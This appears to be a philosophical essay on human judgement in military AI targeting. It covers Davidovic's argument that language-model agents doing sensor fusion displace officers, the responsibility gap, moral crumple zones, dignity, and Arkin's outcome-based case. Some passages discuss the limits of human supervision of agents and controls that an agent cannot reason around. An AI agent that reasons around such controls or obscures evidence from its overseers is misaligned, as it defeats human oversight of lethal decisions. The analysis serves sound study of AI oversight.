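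This objection applies even if software doesn't decide things as a person does. Heller (2023), who rejects most human-centred criticism of autonomous weapons, thinks the usual appeal to moral judgement assumes that software does decide this way. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that the issue is that a machine now fills a role people had understood to rest on human judgement. In the example of the lorry, it makes no difference whether we say the software "decided" to leave out the second photograph, because an analyst used to choose the photographs and now nobody does.

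### Davidovic's argument about language-model agents

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) extends this worry to agents that connect a language model to tools such as databases and sensors. Such an agent takes an order in plain language, plans the steps, carries them out, examines the results and repeats until it reaches the goal.

Davidovic's main example is data fusion, combining reports from many sources into a single picture. Anduril's Lattice, a command system, already does this with thousands of sensors, though she knows of no public evidence that a language model runs it. She expects armies to use agents for this soon. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from planning campaigns to executing the kill chain. A few days after its release, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million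 prize for software that lets people direct unmanned vehicles in ordinary language.

Suppose a radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour while a camera tracker measures 38. With older software, engineers have to write rules for each pair of sensors. An agent could infer from the context that both sensors are probably tracking the same vehicle from different angles and with different delays. If that inference is wrong, the officer's screen shows two vehicles as one, with no sign of the second.

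In another of her examples, a commander says that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. Nobody programmed the system to look for hostages. The agent searches all the sensor data, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and identifies the most likely truck and explains why.

Davidovic identifies four features that make agents good at such work, and argues that the same features take authority away from people.

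| Feature | What the agent can do | What people no longer control |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another sensor, accept a lower confidence level, or ask a person | When the evidence is good enough, and when somebody should look |
| Interpretation | Make sense of conflicting reports, and of its own instructions | What the reports and the rules mean in this case |
| Goal-directedness | Break an order into smaller goals and reorder them as things change | How the commander's intention turns into particular tasks |
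| Dynamic memory | Use earlier events to reassess new ones | The background against which a situation looks dangerous or harmless |

Memory may be the hardest of these for an officer to check. An agent might rate an area as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later because a new radar pattern resembles one that came before an ambush. Two situations that look identical to the officer can therefore lead to different recommendations, and the officer may be unable to tell whether the agent has information the officer lacks or has made a mistake.

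Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human judgement does its job in a strike only if it is a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
2. The analysis and fusion of data largely explain why an army hit one target and not another.
3. When language-model agents do this work, they take over the initiative and interpretation that people used to supply.
4. Human judgement in that part of the process then becomes ineffectual, so using such agents there is incompatible with the human judgement that governments say they require.

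Davidovic considers three objections. One is that people already exercised their judgement when they designed and tested the agent. She agrees that people need not decide at every step, but thinks that judgement can be too remote from an outcome to explain it. An agent that sets its own smaller goals and revises them from memory may act in ways that neither its developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain.

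Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She takes this more seriously, but doubts that anyone could follow so many steps in real time without using another agent. The supervisor would then be judging whether the software was behaving normally rather than whether there was a family in the lorry, and armies would train different people for those two tasks.

Davidovic answers the last objection, the argument from final approval, with an example. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

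### Whether human staff do the same

Davidovic's argument faces a difficulty because the police officer in this example is human. Commanders have always depended on staff who select, combine and interpret reports, as the general at Thompson's wing did. If selecting the evidence displaces the judgement of whoever receives it, then intelligence officers have always displaced their commanders' judgement.

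Davidovic can accept this point and keep her conclusion. She claims that human judgement loses its effect in the part of the process that the agent takes over. When analysts do that work, the judgement there is still human, though it isn't the commander's. But this means that a person at the end of the chain was never enough, with or without AI. If an army replaces its analysts with agents and keeps the general, it removes the judgement that mattered most in many strikes.

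There are also practical differences between an analyst and an agent. A commander can ask an analyst what worried them about a report, and the analyst may mention something nobody thought to record. An analyst who hides a doubt may face an inquiry. Different analysts tend to make different mistakes, while a thousand copies of one agent may all misread the same kind of report.

But the comparison doesn't always favour people. In Kabul, analysts and commanders misread an aid worker's car for eight hours. Nobody could rerun their reasoning with one fact changed, and an analyst's explanation after the event is often partly a reconstruction. With an agent, investigators could remove the blue clothing from the data and check whether the agent still flagged the same truck. They could repeat the test many times, which matters because a language model may give different answers to the same input.

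Her claim about explanation also seems too strong. Suppose a commander orders attacks on rocket launchers in a valley, and an agent correctly finds one. Most people would say the army hit it because the commander wanted launchers destroyed and this was a launcher. If the agent had instead mistaken a tractor for a launcher, its interpretation would be the main explanation. So the commander's judgement may explain the successes well enough but explain very little about the mistakes, which are the cases where people most want someone's judgement to have made a difference.

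How far an agent displaces the officer then depends on what the officer can still examine. In the hostage example, the agent could show the three camera images, and the officer could make a real contribution to the decision by taking half a minute to judge whether the blue patch looks like a jacket or a tarpaulin. If the agent has merged 6,000 reports into one symbol on a map, the officer has no comparable way to check it, and Davidovic's conclusion looks right.

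### What Davidovic would do

Davidovic considers banning such agents from data fusion and battle management, but thinks a ban is unrealistic because armies and companies already use them widely. She would instead stop treating human judgement as the central safeguard wherever it cannot work. In her view, insisting on it there is "window dressing" and distracts from measures that could reduce the danger.

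Those measures include testing agents in realistic conditions with the people who will use them, and having testers try to make the agents fail. She also wants some controls that no language model interprets. For example, ordinary code could block any nomination that lacks an image from the past two days. If engineers kept this rule outside the agent's control, the agent could not reason its way around it, though it might still supply the wrong image.

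Where people do keep a role, she wants limits on how far their judgement may be from the outcome. The limit would depend on why they are involved, which might be for safety, responsibility, dignity or the stability of institutions. An engineer's work months earlier, for example, could do a lot for safety but very little for dignity.

Her warning about false reassurance is sound, but even after an agent has done the earlier work, the officer who gives the last approval can catch a late change, such as the arrival of a school bus. However, that officer cannot make up for bad data fusion and should not have to answer for it.

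### Who is responsible when a person signs

If the agent's interpretation best explains a mistake, it may seem unfair to blame the officer who approved the strike. This is another case of the responsibility gap, a term Matthias introduced in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control. Normally a manufacturer's manual describes how a machine will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by using the machine as described. But a machine that learns in use may behave in ways the manual could not have covered.

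One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not predict this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong. Sparrow (2007), in an article also called *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an unmanned aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned its buyers of the risk, the commander did not control its choice, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but cannot bear the blame.

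Adapted to a decision aid, the argument looks like this:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a death only if that person had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. An officer who relies on an aid often cannot tell that a particular output is wrong.
3. The developers could not predict that output, and nobody can meaningfully punish software.
4. So when an aid's error leads to a wrongful death, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

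Sparrow adds that armies may not use a means of war if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought requiring human approval would avoid this problem for a while, until faster combat pushed armies to drop the requirement. But he also saw that a version of the problem would remain, because a fighter pilot may have to rely on icons that a computer has already sorted into friends and enemies. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong.

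Matthias discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in areas without an experienced pathologist. He considers having an expert verify each output, but dismisses the idea because nobody would need the software if there were an expert to check it. An army does have experts, but too few to read all the intelligence, which is why it wants the aid. The officer who signs off has therefore usually not repeated the aid's work, and often could not have.

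Yet a person who cannot tell whether a particular output is wrong may still know how often the outputs are wrong. Sparrow accepts that a commander who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because the commander accepted that risk. He resists the comparison for fully autonomous weapons because they choose their own targets. The comparison fits decision aids much better, since people still have to act on the output. A commander who knows an aid's error rate and gives the staff no time to find the errors has accepted the same sort of risk. Somebody is then to blame, although it may not be the officer who signed.

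The gap is harder to close if an aid learns during operations or builds up a memory, because last month's error rate may no longer describe it and the commander cannot know what risk the staff are taking. Some philosophers suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would give a victim's family somebody to question, but it would still be unfair to punish that person for something nobody could foresee.

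### The moral crumple zone

A signature can also make the wrong person look responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology.

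Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators judged it by the level in another tank, which was full, and shut down pumps that they should have left running. Within about two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and engineers had designed a control room in which the operators could not see what was happening.

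She also examines Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots kept raising the nose until the aircraft fell into the sea less than five minutes later. They made serious errors, but two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts on other planes. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover itself fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

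Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced them to the software. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident gets immediate publicity, when the operator had some sign of trouble but no means to deal with it, and when the machine performed as designed.

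A mistaken strike with a decision aid could easily meet all these conditions. The news spreads within hours, the company can say that its software worked as designed, and the log contains the name of the officer who pressed "accept". If that officer had twenty seconds to decide and the screen didn't show the crucial photograph, blaming the officer alone would be unfair. It would also leave the commander who set that pace free to impose it on the next officer.

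Elish's idea does not excuse everyone who signs. An officer with four requests a day who ignored a playground on the next screen deserves blame, because the officer had the information and the time. An army also does not always look for someone to punish. After the Kabul strike, its reviews found no misconduct, and responsibility was spread so widely that no individual took much of it. A signature can thus lead to unfair blame after one strike and to no blame after another, and it does not show who had control in either case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's "tracing" condition is meant to settle part of the question of control before anything goes wrong.

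### Dignity and the person selected

Sparrow's concern with responsibility is partly a concern with respect. He writes that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin". He also thinks that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons. From this one can build an argument about people whom an aid selects:

1. Killing an enemy is compatible with respect only if a person takes responsibility for deciding that this human being may be killed.
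2. An aid that scores people treats each of them as a set of data.
3. Someone who approves the aid's output without considering the individual has not taken responsibility for that decision in any serious sense.
4. An army therefore wrongs the people it kills in this way, even if they were lawful targets.

According to a reply to Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016), published under the same title in the same journal and year, his objection to autonomous weapons is that they fail to express respect for enemy combatants, or even express disrespect. The reply denies that this distinguishes them from weapons that nearly everyone accepts. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not consider anyone in it as an individual, so if respect requires such attention, armies have long failed to show it.

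A defender of the dignity argument could answer that the gunners' commander does take responsibility for killing whoever is in the trench, because they are enemy soldiers at their posts. Respect then doesn't require anyone to know their names. But an army that uses software to pick out a particular man at home is claiming that he is a fighter, although he is not in a trench or in uniform. It seems reasonable that somebody should be able to give a reason for that claim.

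Who or what suggests a target matters less than why an officer approves it. An informer may name a man out of greed or spite, with no respect for him, and an army can still treat the man properly if an officer checks the tip and finds independent evidence. The same should be true of a name from a computer. The machine has only drawn attention to the man if the officer can say, "He commanded the mortar team that fired on us on Tuesday." But if the officer can say only that the man scored seven out of ten, no person has given a reason for his death, and the approval has not removed the wrong.

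By this standard, the twenty-second checks that Israeli officers described to +972 Magazine would be a serious failure of respect, if the descriptions are accurate. They would be just as bad if clerks had compiled the target list by hand. Heller argues that objections to autonomous weapons rely on an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. His criticism also applies here, because a person who selects targets out of hatred does not respect their dignity merely by being human.

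The dignity argument is also much less relevant to objects such as rocket launchers, which are not owed respect, although their crews may be inside. Most people would presumably rather live because a machine correctly identified them as civilians than die because a thoughtful officer made a mistake. Dignity is a reason for an army to have somebody consider each person it means to kill, but a poor reason to reject information that might save that person's life.

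### Whether fewer deaths would justify less judgement

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who also designed the "ethical governor", has made the best-known argument from outcomes. It has a simple structure:

1. If two ways of choosing targets achieve the same military result, an army should use the one that kills fewer civilians.
2. Machines can help to kill fewer civilians than people would kill by deciding alone.
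3. An army should therefore use the machines, even if people then exercise less judgement of their own.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives several reasons to expect machines to do better than people. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when identification is uncertain. It can have better sensors than a person, combine more information, and work without fear or anger. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", a form of confirmation bias that affects people under stress. It could also report crimes by the soldiers around it.

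He supports this with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, which included damaging property or hitting and kicking people unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

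These figures count against any idealised picture of soldiers, but they have little bearing on targeting aids. Software that recommends buildings to strike to a staff officer will not stop a frightened soldier from kicking someone at a checkpoint. The pressure to shoot first hardly applies to an MQ-9 crew thousands of kilometres from the fighting. An aid could reduce scenario fulfilment by drawing attention to facts that contradict a mistaken belief, or make it worse by giving that belief a high score. Arkin's points about better sensors and more information apply most directly to aids.

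Arkin says the technology still faces "daunting problems", including telling combatants from civilians and assigning responsibility. Elsewhere he calls the present level of civilian casualties utterly unacceptable, but would restrict autonomous weapons to narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he proposes that people accept the technology once it can outperform soldiers at avoiding civilian casualties. Deptula makes a similar case from a military point of view in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that well-designed weapons in the hands of experienced operators could improve the ethical use of force.

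Whether an aid meets Arkin's threshold depends on whether one counts civilian deaths per strike or in total. An aid may reduce the deaths in each strike while making many more strikes possible. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes without an aid, with an average of one civilian death per strike, and 400 strikes with the aid, with an average of 0.5. Deaths per strike fall by half, but total deaths rise from 100 to 200. Halving the deaths per strike reduces the total only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

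That comparison may make the aid look worse than it is if the army would eventually have carried out all 400 strikes without it. The army would then have killed 400 people over a longer war, so the aid would have saved 200. The disagreement is largely about whether faster targeting makes the same attacks happen sooner or adds targets that nobody would otherwise have thought worth attacking. When a staff runs out of important targets and the software keeps nominating minor ones, it seems more likely that faster targeting is adding targets.

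*Crimes of Dispassion* responds to the hope that machines without emotions will fight more humanely. It warns that systematic killing can lead to more violence, and points to colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, in which organised systems enabled some of the worst destruction. These cases are good evidence that removing anger does not make killing humane, but weaker evidence about an army that is trying to spare civilians, because many of the people who ran those systems wanted to destroy civilian populations.

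If an aid reduced total civilian deaths, unaided judgement would be hard to defend. Suppose officers working alone would kill twenty civilians during an operation and officers with an aid would kill twelve. Anyone who insisted on unaided judgement would have to justify the eight additional deaths to the victims' families. But the army could also keep the aid and give its officers time to check its advice. If checking reduced the deaths to nine, the extra judgement would have saved three more people. If the deaths instead rose to fourteen because officers kept rejecting good advice, those who value human judgement for its own sake would have to admit that it had caused two more deaths.

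### A soldier's case for keeping the decision

Ray Ramos bases his argument in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) on a mistake he made while leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In August 2009, his platoon had been fighting in the mountains of Khowst for about twenty hours when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

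Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. But he opposes letting a machine decide in close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He believes telling these apart takes a kind of judgement that more data and computing power will not supply.

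Ramos's story does little to support that belief, since an experienced officer with excellent troops and several sources of information judged wrongly. It does support having better information, which he also wants. Researchers could show the same scenes to soldiers and machines to test whether software can learn to interpret the child's behaviour. If the machines did better, Ramos would need another reason to keep the decision with a person.

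After the shooting, Ramos knew what he had believed and why, and he could tell his commander without waiting for an investigation. An officer who had simply accepted a target from a screen could also have said "my responsibility", but might not have been able to explain the mistake. The kind of aid Ramos wishes he had had would not create this problem. A warning that a report conflicted with the positions of his own troops would have given him a reason to hold fire and left the decision to him.
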